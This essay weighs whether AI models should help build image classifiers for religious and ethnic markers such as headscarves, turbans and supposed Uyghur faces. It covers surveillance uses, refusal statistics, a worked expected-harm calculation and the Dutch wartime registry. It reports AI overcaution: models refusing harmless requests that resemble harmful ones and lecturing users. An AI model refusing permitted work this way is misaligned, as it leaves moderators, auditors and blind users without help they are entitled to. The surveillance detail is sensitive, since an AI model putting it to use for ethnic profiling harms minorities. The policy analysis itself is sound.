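# Should AI models help build classifiers for religious and ethnic visual markers?

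## What these classifiers detect and what it means to help build one

An image classifier is software that assigns a picture, or part of one, to one of a set of categories, such as breeds of dog or kinds of tumour. The categories can also be religious and ethnic visual markers, meaning things visible in an image that people associate with a religion or an ethnic group, such as a headscarf, a turban, a cross, a tattoo or a supposed type of face. Companies and governments have built such classifiers for years. More recently, general AI models, which can hold a conversation and write code, have become able to do much of the building, and some can do the classifying themselves. Few people have written directly about whether they should, though related arguments in data protection, research ethics and the regulation of biometrics are much older.

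A moderator at a social network has a few thousand hateful images and wants to know which contain a headscarf, because she suspects her filter misses attacks on Muslim women. A security firm with a street camera feed wants an alert whenever a woman in a headscarf walks past. Both jobs need nearly the same software, a program that finds headscarves, though the firm's version must also handle blurrier pictures and a continuous stream. An AI model told only to improve a headscarf detector could be working for either.

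A program that detects headscarves can also be used to find women who aren't wearing one. Iran requires women to cover their hair, and UN investigators found that the authorities had put facial recognition software at the entrance gate of a Tehran university partly to find women without a hijab, as the Irish Examiner reported in *Iran electronically scans women for headscarf violations, UN report warns*.

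### Four kinds of marker

Markers differ a good deal in how much they reveal about a person. Some worn items follow religion closely. Pew Research Center's *Religious clothing and personal appearance* (2021) reports that in India 84% of Muslim men wear a skullcap and 69% of Sikh men wear a turban. A covered head is much poorer evidence. Among Muslim women, 89% cover their heads outside the home, but so do 86% of Sikh women and 59% of Hindu women. Because Hindus far outnumber everyone else, most women in India who cover their heads are Hindu. The practice also varies by region, with 84% of Hindu women covering their heads in central India and 22% in the south.

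Religious clothing also varies with devotion. Pew Research Center found that 86% of Muslim men who call religion very important in their lives wear skullcaps, compared with 67% of other Muslim men. A skullcap detector would therefore identify devout Muslim men more reliably than less devout ones, which makes it suitable for some purposes but not others.

A symbol on an object or a building is weaker evidence about any individual. A cross on a wall shows something about the building but little about a man walking past it. A symbol's meaning can also change. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), a safety report on an early model that could take pictures as input, includes an example in which the model gave the medieval meaning of a Templar cross but missed its modern adoption by American hate groups.

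Marks on the body range from nearly useless to very telling as signs of religion. Beards are among the least useful. In India, 83% of Sikh men have one, but so do 64% of Muslim men, 51% of Buddhist men and 48% of Christian men. The tilak, a mark that Hindu men put on their foreheads, separates groups better (53% of Hindu men wear it, against 7% of Sikh men). It also hints at caste, since 76% of Brahmin men wear it. Tattoos are harder to hide because they are permanent. Someone who feels unsafe can leave a pendant at home, but a Coptic Christian in Egypt with the customary small cross tattooed on the wrist can only cover it with a sleeve.

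Software can detect a headscarf without judging the wearer's religion, but inferring ethnicity from facial features and skin means making a claim about the person. The label "Uyghur" (the Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people of north-western China) makes such a claim, while "dark hair" only describes what is visible. The claim is also unreliable, because ancestry, language and self-description define an ethnic group, and appearance matches these only loosely. In *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes*, Lippe, Holla and colleagues (2020) tried a ready-made object detector whose labels included "Nigerian" and "Muslimah". On memes that attacked Black people and Muslims, it returned labels such as Nigerian, Ugandan and Ethiopian, although a photograph of a face can't show someone's nationality.

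### How a classifier comes about

Somebody first chooses the categories, and that choice affects the result more than one might expect, even for a seemingly easy category like "hijab". When Pew asked Indian Muslim women which covering they generally wear, 64% answered burqa, 12% niqab and only 8% hijab, so a classifier for hijabs in the narrow sense would miss most of the women its buyer probably had in mind.

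*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, a model that matches pictures with written labels, reports a starker case. The researchers gave CLIP photographs of faces and a list of labels that combined race and gender categories with words like "thief" and "gorilla". CLIP put 35.0% of the children aged three to nine into a criminal or non-human category. When the researchers added the label "child", without changing the model, the share fell to 4.3%.

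Next, people label examples by recording which category each picture belongs to. For *AHA-Memes* (2026), a test collection of Arabic memes, annotators labelled 5,000 memes for about $4,000, or 80 cents each. They counted a meme as hateful if it attacked people over a protected characteristic such as religion or ethnicity, but not if it was merely rude. Labelling faces can take more work. In *Uyghur Surveillance & Ethnicity Detection Analytics in China*, an expert report from the surveillance-industry research group IPVM, Healy (2021) estimated that a Uyghur detector needs thousands of hand-picked Uyghur faces and probably thousands of hours of work.

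During training, the software labels each example, compares its label with the human one, and adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the error. It repeats this until the errors level off. The trained classifier then gives each new picture a confidence score. Healy cites a programming guide from the Chinese cloud company Kingsoft in which a sample face scored 48.7% for being Uyghur, and a Chinese police standard that recommends scoring people's membership of an ethnic group from 0 to 100.

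A classifier's score leads to a decision only once someone picks a threshold. Kingsoft's sample face triggers an alarm set at 40 but not one set at 50. The CLIP researchers saw the effect of lowering the threshold when they ran the model on portraits of members of the US Congress. At a threshold of 4%, the most likely labels were ones like "lawmaker" and "legislator". At 0.5%, labels such as "nanny" and "housekeeper" appeared for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men.

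General models have made much of this labour optional. Older video software could find only the objects its makers had trained it to find. A vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text as input, has been trained on so many captioned images that a user can describe what to look for. *Machine Surveillance is Being Super-Charged by Large AI Models* (Stanley, 2025), an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, gives the instruction "alert me if a Black man enters the neighborhood" as a troubling example. It also cites prices of $1.68 to analyse one programmer's 68,000 photographs and around ten cents to analyse an hour of video.

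By late 2025, Meta's SAM 3 could take a short noun phrase, outline every matching object in a picture or short video, and follow each one from frame to frame. As Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) explain in *SAM 3*, the model scores each candidate region by multiplying the probability that the object is anywhere in the image by the probability that the region matches, given that the object is present. Processing an image takes 30 milliseconds on a single high-end chip, even with more than a hundred detected objects. The paper's example phrase is "yellow school bus", but the model accepts any simple noun phrase for something that can be located in a scene, which presumably includes turbans. Meta has published the model for anyone to download.

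The results are still not dependable. In 2021, CLIP picked the right description of a surveillance image 91.8% of the time, but accuracy fell to 51.1% when the researchers added a deliberately similar wrong answer, such as a car park with a red car when the car was white. Models have improved a great deal since, but Stanley reports that a 2025-era security product still gave results ranging from superb to dreadful. The CLIP researchers also expected such models to lower the skill that niche surveillance tools require, and setting up a headscarf alert now takes roughly as much skill as writing a sentence.

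### From a headscarf to a person on a list

Four steps lead from a picture to a consequence for someone. The first is marker detection, which means identifying something visible, such as a headscarf. The second is group inference, which means concluding that the wearer is Muslim. Third, someone may make a record tied to a person, such as an entry that this woman passed this corner at 8:40. The fourth is an action for or against that person.

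The moderator in the opening example can stop after detecting markers, because she only wants to sort images. The woman in a meme is often a stranger from a stock photograph, and nobody intends to trace her. Some moderation software classifies only the meme, not the people in it. *ExPO-HM* (2025) asks a model whether a meme attacks people for their religion, race, sex, nationality or disability. *MIMIC* (2024), a project on anti-Muslim memes, feeds the caption and the picture into one model, which classifies them together.

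Other moderation tools go further and infer which group the people pictured belong to. The winning entry in Facebook's 2020 contest for hateful-meme detectors, described in Zhu's *Enhance Multimodal Transformer With External Label And In-Domain Pretrain* (2020), ran a face classifier on every meme and fed the resulting race and gender labels into the detector. It did not name anyone or keep files on them. It is hard to tell whether these labels helped, because Zhu reports a clear gain in one model from adding race, gender and topic labels but doesn't separate their effects. Lippe and colleagues, who came fourth, blamed many of their errors on the model's inability to work out which group a meme was about, but their score on the contest's first test set fell from 79.06 to 78.21 when they added object labels meant to fix this.

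"Content moderation" can also include screening pictures for people's ethnicity. The Chinese company Alibaba offered a moderation service that, by Healy's account, could recognise Uyghur faces in online pictures and flag the pictures for review or removal. Unlike a hate filter, which removes images for the harm they do to a group, this feature made the mere presence of a Uyghur a reason for scrutiny.

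Street cameras with these classifiers are built to track individuals as well as detect their ethnicity. The Chinese manufacturer Dahua put Uyghur detection into police software and advertised "real-time Uyghur warnings", and a *New York Times* investigation that Healy quotes described a Chinese system that "keeps records of their comings and goings". Such a record can begin without a name. *Attribute-based people search* (2025) describes software that finds people in video from a written description, and a patent from the Chinese firm SenseTime gives the example of searching for "a middle-aged Uyghur man with sunglasses and a beard". Although each of those attributes fits many people, the combination may fit only one person on a given street in a given hour.

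Not every system needs all of these steps. Iran's cameras don't need to infer a woman's religious group, because the authorities punish bare hair whatever she believes. A rule that allowed marker detection and forbade only conclusions about religion would therefore still permit the Iranian system.

The chain can also end in a benefit to someone. OpenAI worked with Be My Eyes, a company that makes tools for blind people, on an app that describes photographs. Its testers repeatedly said they wanted to know what people looked like, including people they met, people in social media posts, and themselves. OpenAI set out to let the app describe faces without naming anyone. If the app describes "a woman in a green headscarf" to a blind user, the software only detects the marker, though the user may well privately infer the woman's religion, as a sighted person would.

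### Classifying a face and recognising a person

News reports tend to call all of this facial recognition, which blurs two techniques. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a briefing for US lawmakers, reserves the term for technology that identifies or verifies an individual. Such software turns a face into a set of measurements and compares them with measurements from stored photographs, so it needs an earlier picture of that very person. An ethnicity classifier needs no earlier picture of the person, only pictures of other people. (European law has a separate term, biometric categorisation, for sorting people by data about their bodies.)

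NIST, the US standards agency, has split its testing programme along this line, into one track for recognition and one for what it calls face analysis. In *FATE*, a slide presentation from the agency, Hanaoka (2025) classes "same person or not?" as recognition and "how old?" as analysis. Healy insists that ethnicity detection is a separate development effort and a significant investment, though vendors often market it as an add-on to recognition.

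Face recognition and ethnicity classification can be used separately or together. A city could ban face recognition and still have cameras that sort passers-by by supposed ethnicity. A phone can unlock for its owner without estimating the owner's ancestry. Police who have both techniques can infer a person's group and find their name and personal record at the same time. In 2023, OpenAI treated the two as separate problems. It trained its model to refuse more than 98% of requests to identify people, and added other refusals for most questions about sensitive traits such as race.

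### The kinds of help an AI model can give

A model can help build a classifier by helping to plan it, which includes choosing the categories and deciding how to measure errors, by finding existing image collections, or by labelling new pictures. Labelling used to be the slow part, but Carion and colleagues roughly doubled their pace by training a language model on human accept-or-reject decisions and having it check outlines in place of human reviewers. Labelling headscarves is clerical work, but labelling faces as Uyghur or not means inferring each person's ethnicity, so a model that labels this data is already making the disputed inference.

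Writing and debugging code is probably the most common kind of help and the hardest to judge from outside. A training script for recognizing headscarves differs from one for dog breeds only in a folder name and a list of labels. A programmer who pastes in an error message may not reveal the project's purpose, and may not know it. A sales proposal contains no engineering, but it is easier to judge because it has to tell the buyer what the product is for, such as alerting police to each member of a minority.

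A model can also classify the images itself, one request at a time, instead of helping to build a classifier. Models already differ widely in how often they refuse requests of this kind. *VISTA* (2026) tested six vision-language models, none of them among today's leaders, with questions about pictured people. Four refused at most 2.2% of the time for any demographic group. The other two, Qwen2-VL and Phi-3.5-Vision, refused between 35% and 65% of the time, and their rates varied by group. Qwen2-VL, for example, refused 50.8% of the questions about Asian people and 35.4% of those about Black people. Its usual explanation was that one should not judge by appearance.

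## Three answers and the case for each

A developer who wants a model to behave more predictably than Qwen2-VL has to settle on a rule. The model could refuse all help with classifiers for religious and ethnic markers. It could help with all of them unless the user clearly intends harm. Or it could decide case by case, based on what each system is for, what it outputs and where it will run. Hardly anyone has defended any of these as a rule for AI assistants. The best arguments come from people addressing US legislators, the drafters of European law, journal editors or companies that test their own software for bias. Their arguments don't always carry over to AI assistants, since a good reason to ban a product may not justify a model's refusal to debug a script.

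### Refuse the whole category

Stark and Hutson (2022) make the fullest case for abolition in a law review article, *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence*. They ask American lawmakers to ban software that revives physiognomy, the old practice of judging people's inner nature from their looks. Their definition covers any system that uses someone's physical or behavioural characteristics to infer character, abilities, future prospects or "protected class status", the American legal term for traits such as religion and ethnicity. It therefore includes a Uyghur detector, even if the detector's makers claim nothing about what Uyghurs are like.

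The history explains why Stark and Hutson put ethnicity next to character. In the eighteenth century, the Swiss theologian Johann Kaspar Lavater collected facial features to judge individuals by them. A century later, the British statistician Francis Galton merged photographs of people charged with crimes, hoping to find a typical criminal face. He didn't find one, but he and others went on to look for outward signs of a whole group's character, which an observer could read from a distance. One of Galton's early projects used merged photographs to look for a "Jewish type". Stark and Hutson regard today's software as the same kind of project.

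Stark and Hutson also reject safeguards. If officials measured skulls with calipers today, requiring a supervisor to check the measurements would imply that the practice was sound and only needed better management. Stark and Hutson think consent forms and human review imply the same about physiognomic software. They don't think better training data helps either, since collecting it means watching more people. Good intentions don't reassure them, because phrenologists (who read character from the shape of the skull) also believed they were making criminal justice fairer.

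That reply does not adequately address some systems. Stark and Hutson dismiss assistive uses in a few sentences. Their example is exam-monitoring software that threatens the rights of disabled students, which has little in common with an app that describes a photograph to a blind person. They concede that their definition groups seemingly benign tools with harmful ones, and answer that many common tools also rest on physiognomic ideas.

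The charge of pseudoscience also fits some classifiers better than others. *Physiognomy in the Age of AI*, a book chapter on the same revival, examines two cases, software that supposedly identified criminals and software that supposedly identified gay people. Ethnicity is different because faces do carry some information about ancestry. IPVM's *PRC Minority Ethnicity Recognition Research Targeted Uyghurs, Breached Ethical Standards* describes a 2018 study in which researchers photographed 300 students in ideal light, 100 each of Uyghur, Tibetan and Korean ethnicity. Their best method classified the faces with 78% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. A legislator who bans such software on the grounds that it can't work will struggle to defend the ban once the software works even partly. A stronger objection is to how people would use an ethnicity detector that worked.

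The digital rights group Access Now and four other organisations made that objection in Europe in *Prohibit biometric categorisation in publicly accessible spaces, and any discriminatory biometric categorisation* (2023), written while the EU's AI Act was still a proposal. It called for a ban on selling or using any system that sorts people by protected traits, including religion and ethnic origin, or infers those traits. The groups wanted this ban to hold "in all circumstances" because, they argued, such sorting threatens discrimination wherever it happens. They also wanted to end all biometric categorisation in public places, workplaces and schools, because even hair colour can serve as a proxy for race. They could also quote the biometrics industry's own association, which had written that using face recognition algorithms to learn about a person's characteristics "is not science".

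EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, held that no safeguards could make categorising people by protected characteristics acceptable in a democratic society. It left open a narrow exemption for assistive uses of emotion recognition, but none for sorting people by religion or ethnicity. EDRi was addressing the sale and use of such systems, which is quite different from an AI model helping with code.

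It is less clear how far these bans would extend to clothing. Stark and Hutson note that nineteenth-century physiognomists read dress and gesture as well as faces, and Access Now and its partners complained about a Czech company whose software let police judge people by what they wear. But a program that only detects a headscarf in a meme, without inferring anything about the wearer, doesn't obviously fall under either definition. Someone who wants models to refuse to help build marker detectors as well needs a further argument, presumably that detection leads too easily to inference.

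Yves Moreau, an engineering professor at KU Leuven in Belgium, has campaigned against an earlier stage, the research. Research is the closer parallel to a model's help, because a paper also gives a method to people its authors never meet. Retraction Watch (2020) reported that Moreau had compiled a dossier of roughly 80 papers on DNA fingerprinting in China. By his count, more than 100 papers on the forensic genetics of Tibetan and Muslim minorities had at least one co-author from the Chinese police. His campaign led one journal to announce the retraction of 18 articles, according to the Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP. He has also pressed for the withdrawal of the 2018 face study. He asked IPVM whether anyone really needs models that track groups as vulnerable as Tibetans and Uyghurs, and called the idea that technology is neutral "moral disengagement".

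But the retractions were made on narrower grounds than Moreau's argument. The journal *Human Genetics* withdrew a paper on ethnic groups across China because its editors doubted the consent process, as The Intercept (2021) reported. Curtin University in Australia found that a researcher there who co-wrote the face study had obtained neither informed consent nor the required ethical approvals. Even if all 300 students had signed a proper consent form, Moreau's objection would still apply, because the person most at risk is a Uyghur in Xinjiang whom the researchers never photographed.

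The case for having AI models refuse all such requests starts with the fact that a classifier for a minority gives whoever holds it some power over that minority, whatever its builder intended. The model can't verify the user's stated purpose, and anyone can copy or sell a working classifier. Governments have used population registries against the people listed in them, although clerks had often compiled the records for mundane reasons. Wrongly agreeing to help could contribute to a detention that no later correction undoes, which is worse than the lost time that usually results from a wrong refusal. Under a flat rule, users also gain nothing by lying about their purpose, because the answer doesn't depend on it.

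### Help unless harm is apparent

The publisher Wiley came close to stating this view. In 2019 it defended the face study as an article "about a specific technology, not any application of that technology", and added that the field benefits from research on people who aren't white. On this view, toolmakers are responsible for the tool itself and users for how they apply it. But the study had found that the facial regions it singled out were useful only for recognising ethnicity and unsuitable for general face recognition, so the work could hardly make face recognition fairer.

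Testing whether a system treats groups unequally usually requires knowing who belongs to which group, and companies often don't know. For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020), Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues interviewed 38 people at 26 organisations who worked on bias testing or on the rules around it. Almost all described access to demographic data as a serious obstacle. One product manager told them, "Every time we do one of these assessments, people ask, 'Where's race?'" Companies that collected their own data nearly always had people's age and gender, but few outside employment, healthcare and parts of finance had race, so most didn't try to test for racial bias.

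Governments have the same trouble. When a presidential order required US agencies to assess whether their programmes were equitable, 21 of 25 reported substantial data problems, according to Gupta, Wu and colleagues' *The Privacy-Bias Trade-Off* (2023). Meanwhile, the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity* (2024) notes that policymakers increasingly expect the people who build and use AI systems to look for bias in them.

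A classifier that guesses from appearance can fill some of the gap, and it works better than asking people for studying discrimination based on appearance. Such discrimination often depends on how a person looks to others, regardless of what she would write on a form. Andrus and colleagues interviewed a consultant who had worked on a system where users' perceptions of each other's race might be causing problems. To study that, someone has to record what race people appear to be. Similarly, a company that wants to know whether its face-matching software fails women who wear headscarves must first find those women in its test images.

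Andrus and colleagues do not conclude that companies should infer race freely, and they say the goal should not be simply to lower the barriers. One interviewee ruled out inferring race or sexual orientation without fully informed consent, and a few doubted that their own employers would keep such data from being used for other purposes.

Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) develop that worry in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*. They warn that collecting demographic data for fairness can justify more surveillance of the people it should help, and that data gathered for one purpose gets used for another. The US government developed a risk tool in 2019 to guide programmes that keep prisoners from reoffending. In March 2020 the Bureau of Prisons received orders to use it in deciding whom to move to home confinement during the pandemic, a purpose it was not designed for. Andrus and Villeneuve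 also point out that interviews and small samples can reveal unequal treatment without labelling everyone. So the need to measure bias supports helping with a bounded test on a fixed set of images much more strongly than it supports helping to label everybody who walks past a shop.

Refusal also harms people, mainly those with legitimate purposes. *Blind Refusal* (2026) describes how safety training leads models to refuse harmless requests that share surface features with harmful ones. The paper focuses on requests for help getting around unjust or absurd rules, which models refuse without considering whether people should obey those rules. A model that refuses a request because it contains the words "Muslim" and "classifier" makes a similar mistake if it doesn't examine the proposed system.

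Models can also be rude when they refuse. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) sorted the reasons that models gave for refusing a set of test requests. Ethical reasons made up 70% of them, while 23% of the refusals came with no reason. Claude Opus 4.6 appealed to ethics in 92% of its refusals. The replies typically included some negative judgement of the request. That may be fair when the request is vile, but a moderator who wants to protect Muslim women would get a short lecture against profiling them.

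Supporters of helping can also argue that the tools already exist. SAM 3 outlines whatever object a user names, and Chinese firms were selling Uyghur detection before chatbots could write a decent training script. A security ministry with its own engineers loses little when a model refuses to help.

The purpose of code is rarely apparent, so a model that followed this rule would refuse to write the security firm's sales proposal but would write all the software behind it. The rule catches people who are careless or see nothing wrong in what they're doing. There may be more of the second group than expected, given how openly vendors have advertised.

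### Decide by purpose, output and setting

One publisher that received complaints about Chinese research on minorities saw no value in boycotting a whole country's work and preferred to judge each paper on its merits, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's genetic profiling research faces pushback from academic journals over ethics concerns*. An AI model could treat requests the same way. It would consider what the system is for, such as testing a filter or policing a street, and what it outputs, since a count of headscarves in an archive affects people less than an alert about a particular woman. European law takes a somewhat similar approach, because its ban on biometric categorisation depends on a system's objective and design, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains.

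Judging case by case can lead to partial help as well as a yes or a no. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a training method that considers the safety of the answer, not just the question. A model trained this way can answer a dual-use request, meaning one with both legitimate and harmful applications, while leaving out the dangerous part. *DUAL-Bench* (2025), a test for models that take images as input, recommends much the same approach.

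The training paper's case study is biology, where danger rises with detail, so an overview may be harmless when a full protocol isn't. Limiting detail works less well for classifiers, because any textbook contains an overview of how to train one, and detailed instructions are equally useful to the moderator and the security firm. A model can instead vary the design, by offering to sort memes without storing anything about the people in them, or to report totals for a test set rather than a label for each face.

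*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, gives the most developed advice for an AI assistant. It doesn't discuss these classifiers. Its advice on doubtful requests starts from the fact that many people send a model much the same message, which makes the model's replies "more like policies than individual choices".

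The model should imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message in the same context, and choose the reply that would work out best across all of them. For example, suppose the message asks which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when mixed. The model can answer, because most senders are probably curious or asking for safety reasons, the information is easy to find, and a poisoner would gain little from it. The model should hesitate if the message asks for step-by-step instructions for making dangerous gases, because that request is more clearly aimed at harm. Similarly, "which of these memes show a headscarf?" and "alert me when a woman in a headscarf comes in" come from different groups of people.

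The share of bad actors is only one consideration. Askell and colleagues write that some tasks may be so dangerous that a model should decline even if only one user in a million could use them to harm others, while other tasks would be fine even if most of the people asking meant ill, because those people could do little damage or everyone else would gain a lot. The decision also depends on how severe and reversible the harm would be, how many people it would reach and how much difference the model's help makes. Their list of values to weigh includes freedom from undue surveillance, the protection of vulnerable groups and access to information, and they insist that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe.

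### A worked example

For example, suppose 1,000 people ask a model for help with the same headscarf detector. Of these, 990 have decent purposes, and each would gain 1 unit of benefit. The other 10 each want to do something that would cause 10,000 units of harm. The model can't tell the two groups apart, so it must help everyone or no one.

The expected harm from helping the 10 depends on how much the help raises their chance of success. If it raises each one's chance by 2 percentage points, the expected harm is 10 × 10,000 × 0.02 = 2,000 units, against a benefit of 990, and the model should refuse. If it adds only 0.1 percentage points, perhaps because the 10 could have managed nearly as well without it, the expected harm is 10 × 10,000 × 0.001 = 100, and the model should help.

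| | Help adds 2 points | Help adds 0.1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to honest askers | 990 | 990 |
| Expected harm | 2,000 | 100 |
| Net result of helping | −1,010 | +890 |
| Harmful askers per 1,000 at which refusing becomes better | 5 | 91 |

With 10 harmful askers, the break-even point is an added chance of 0.99 points, where the expected harm equals 990. In the bottom row, the added chance is fixed and the number of harmful askers varies.

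Partial help is sometimes better than either full help or refusal. Suppose the model offers a detector that sorts stored images but can't follow a live camera. This version keeps 700 of the 990 units of benefit and adds only 0.1 point to the wrongdoers' chances, for a net result of 700 − 100 = 600. If full help would add 2 points, partial help is better than both full help (−1,010) and refusal (0). If full help would also add only 0.1 point, the limited detector loses 290 units of benefit without reducing the harm.

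### Where the arithmetic gets into trouble

Nobody knows the real numbers. The verdict flipped when one input went from 2 points to 0.1, and no one knows whether a particular piece of code falls above or below 0.99. A provider can study its own traffic for hints about who is asking, but it can't easily see what users do with a classifier once they have it. Measuring a wrongful detention in the same units as a saved afternoon is also a moral judgement. Two careful people could apply the method to the same request and reach opposite verdicts, though they could then find out which number they disagree about.

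Rare disasters make this worse. Suppose one asker in a million is a government that would use the detector against a whole minority and do 100 million units of harm. Among 1,000 askers, the expected number of such governments is 0.001. If the help raises such a government's chance of success by 2 percentage points, the expected harm is 0.001 × 0.02 × 100,000,000 = 2,000 units, as much as from the 10 ordinary wrongdoers combined. A provider could watch its traffic for months without seeing this asker, so half of its estimate of expected harm would be a guess.

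This is a fair point in favour of blanket refusal, but the same reasoning would count against much ordinary camera software. A chatbot also probably improves the chances of a government with its own engineers less than those of any other asker. If it improves them by 0.1 point, those 2,000 units fall to 100.

Users also learn which claims work. The blogger thezvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, discusses a user who claims to be a nurse and asks about overdoses. A model needs a way of deciding that still works when users largely know what it is. In the worked example, suppose half of the honest askers mention a meme filter and only 1 of the 10 wrongdoers does. Among those who mention it, the benefit is 495 and the expected harm (at 2 points) is 200, so the model should help them. Once users learn this, everyone who wants an answer mentions a meme filter, including all 10 wrongdoers,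 and the benefit is again 990 against an expected harm of 2,000.

Askell and colleagues partly allow for this by letting the model decline when the help would do enough harm if the user's story were false, even if this user is honest. A stated purpose should also count for less than features of the system itself, such as whether the code reads a folder of images or a live street camera, although a determined user can change those features afterwards.

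The benefits and risks also fall on different people. In the example, 990 people gain a little convenience, while the members of one minority bear the risk without having been asked. If the model only adds up benefits and harms, enough small conveniences can outweigh persecution. EDRi's position that no safeguard would suffice makes more sense as a rejection of that trade-off than as a prediction that the harms will exceed the benefits. The method can give extra weight to harms that fall on vulnerable people, and Askell and colleagues list consent and vulnerability among the things to consider, but the model has to judge how much extra weight to give.

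### "Someone else will do it anyway"

If users can get the same help elsewhere, refusing prevents less harm, but helping also does less good for honest users. Suppose the figures above assumed that nobody had an alternative, and that in fact 95% of both groups would find equivalent help. The benefit of helping then falls from 990 to about 50, and the expected harm at 2 points falls from 2,000 to 100, so refusing is still better.

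The availability of these classifiers elsewhere is a reason to help only if wrongdoers have better alternatives than honest users do. This is plausible for states, since a police ministry can hire a surveillance company and a small charity that monitors hate speech usually can't. It is much less plausible for a lone harasser, who may depend on a chatbot as heavily as the charity does.

Askell and colleagues count availability in favour of answering but don't treat it as decisive. In the example of the dangerous gases, they add that handing over instructions without hesitation would be out of character for Claude even if the user could find them elsewhere. That remark belongs with the older idea of complicity rather than with arguments about consequences. According to that idea, people can do wrong by taking part in something even when it would have happened without them.

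Moreau's campaign relies on the same idea. The Intercept reports that he and others call the research complicit in human rights violations. When a journal retracts a paper years after publication, police can still use the method. The retraction may discourage similar papers, but the more obvious reason for it is that a journal shouldn't lend its name to such work.

Complicity comes in degrees. Askell and colleagues compare a locksmith who breaks into a house with one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar, and they judge the teacher less culpable. They also hold that users who lie to get help take on part of the responsibility for what follows. By those standards, a model that writes a sales proposal for Uyghur alarms or labels the training faces is deeply involved, while one that fixes a memory error for a stranger is barely involved. Complicity gives a model a firm reason to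 refuse when it knows that the purpose is persecution, even if many other suppliers would help. It gives almost no reason to turn away the moderator, so it can't support refusing the whole category.

Perhaps only people, not models, can be complicit. If so, the responsibility passes to the company that trained the model and chose its rules, and the company then has the same reason to make the model refuse. Opponents of refusal could also question whether refusing avoids complicity if discrimination continues because nobody would help measure it.

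### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is moral, and evidence won't shift it much. A good deal of the rest depends on questions of fact:

- How much did records of religion and ethnicity contribute to past persecutions? If the persecutors would have found their victims nearly as easily without them, the case for refusing everything loses its best historical support.
- Have image classifiers changed what police and governments can do to minorities, or do the authorities rely mainly on identity cards, phones and informers?
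- What do blind users, moderators and auditors actually need? If detecting a headscarf is enough for them, a model could refuse to infer anyone's religion or ethnicity at little cost to honest people.
- How often are the classifiers wrong, and who suffers for it? Poor accuracy undercuts the honest uses, but it doesn't make a police system harmless, since a false alarm can also bring an officer to someone's door.
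- What share of the people who ask for this help mean harm, and can a model tell from the code or the conversation which ones they are?
- Do rules about purpose still work once users know them?
- How much does one model's refusal lower anybody's chance of building such a system, now that Meta gives SAM 3 away? In the worked example, the answer to this question decided the outcome.

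## How population registries were used against religious and ethnic groups

A population registry is an official record of each inhabitant of a place, usually with a current address. If it also records religion or ethnicity, whoever controls it can list the members of one group. Governments have done this several times, and those cases are the main historical argument against building classifiers that could do something similar.

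*The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001) lists ten cases in which officials misused population data in serious human rights abuses, or tried to expand the data when misuse was very likely. Six are from the Holocaust. The other four are the expulsion of Native Americans from their lands, forced migrations in the Soviet Union, the internment of Japanese Americans, and the Rwandan genocide.

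Seltzer, a statistician, and Anderson, a historian, sort population data by how precisely it locates people. National totals can help a politician argue for a policy, but they seldom help anyone round people up. Counts for a village or city block can show officers where to go, and a file of names and addresses shows them which homes to visit. Their list of misuses also includes lending expert staff, which is the closest match to what an AI model provides.

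### The Dutch registry

In the 1930s, Dutch officials built an unusually thorough population registry. H. W. Methorst, who ran the national statistics office, wrote in 1938 that it would follow each person "from cradle to grave", simplify municipal administration and make new social research possible. The registry recorded religion, as many such records did, though nothing in the plan concerned persecution.

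In January 1941, eight months after Germany occupied the Netherlands, the head of the occupation government, Arthur Seyss-Inquart, ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register. The existing entries for religion could not have produced this list, because the Nazis defined Jews by ancestry, including those who had converted or had no religion. The authorities therefore had to ask people to declare their grandparents, and almost everyone did. According to the Anne Frank House's *All Jews need to register*, there were 160,820 registrations, including 140,552 people whom the Nazis classed as fully Jewish.

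*The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (Croes, 2006) describes what happened to the forms. Clerks copied the details onto each person's card in the local registry and attached a tab with a "J", or a "B" for people of mixed descent, to make the cards easier to find. The forms then went to the registry inspectorate in The Hague, where typists made two copies of a card index of Jews. One copy went to the German agency that chose whom to deport.

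Amsterdam alone had about 80,000 Jews, so the typing took months. The German security police didn't want to wait, so they ordered municipalities, province by province, to send in their own lists. In May 1941, Amsterdam's statistics office mapped where the city's Jews lived. The German educational site Lernen aus der Geschichte reproduces the map. J. L. Lentz, who had succeeded Methorst at the registry office, also set up a special registration of Roma. Seltzer and Anderson judge that the Roma fared at least as badly as the Jews.

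A new identity card let officials match people in the street to these files. It had a photograph and a fingerprint, and officials stamped a "J" on the cards of Jews. The card was hard to forge, and even a good forgery could fail because the police could check it against the registry.

A group of forgers around the artist Willem Arondéus therefore tried to destroy the registry itself. On 27 March 1943, eight months after trains began leaving for the death camps, they raided the Amsterdam office and set it on fire, as TracesOfWar's *Raid on the Population Registry of Amsterdam* recounts. The Germans executed twelve people for the attack. The Anne Frank House's *The resistance attacks the population register of Amsterdam* puts the permanent loss at only 15% of the data, but the archive was out of use for a long time, and civil servants in touch with the resistance used the confusion to slip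 in false entries.

Seltzer and Anderson give the death rate among Dutch Jews as 73%, compared with 40% in Belgium and 25% in France. If the roughly 140,000 people whom the Nazis considered full Jews in the Netherlands had died at the Belgian rate, about 46,000 more would have survived. That figure reflects every difference between the two countries, and the registry was only one of them.

### Would the Germans have managed without it?

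The historian J. C. H. Blom, whose argument Croes summarises, gave most weight to the efficiency of the Dutch bureaucracy, especially its near-complete registration and the identity card. Belgium and France had less efficient registries and a stronger tradition of evading officials. Blom also argued that the SS was strong in the civilian government the Germans set up in the Netherlands, while the military administrations in Belgium and France were less willing to help with deportations. The Netherlands also had few forests to hide in, and it bordered only Germany, occupied Belgium and the sea.

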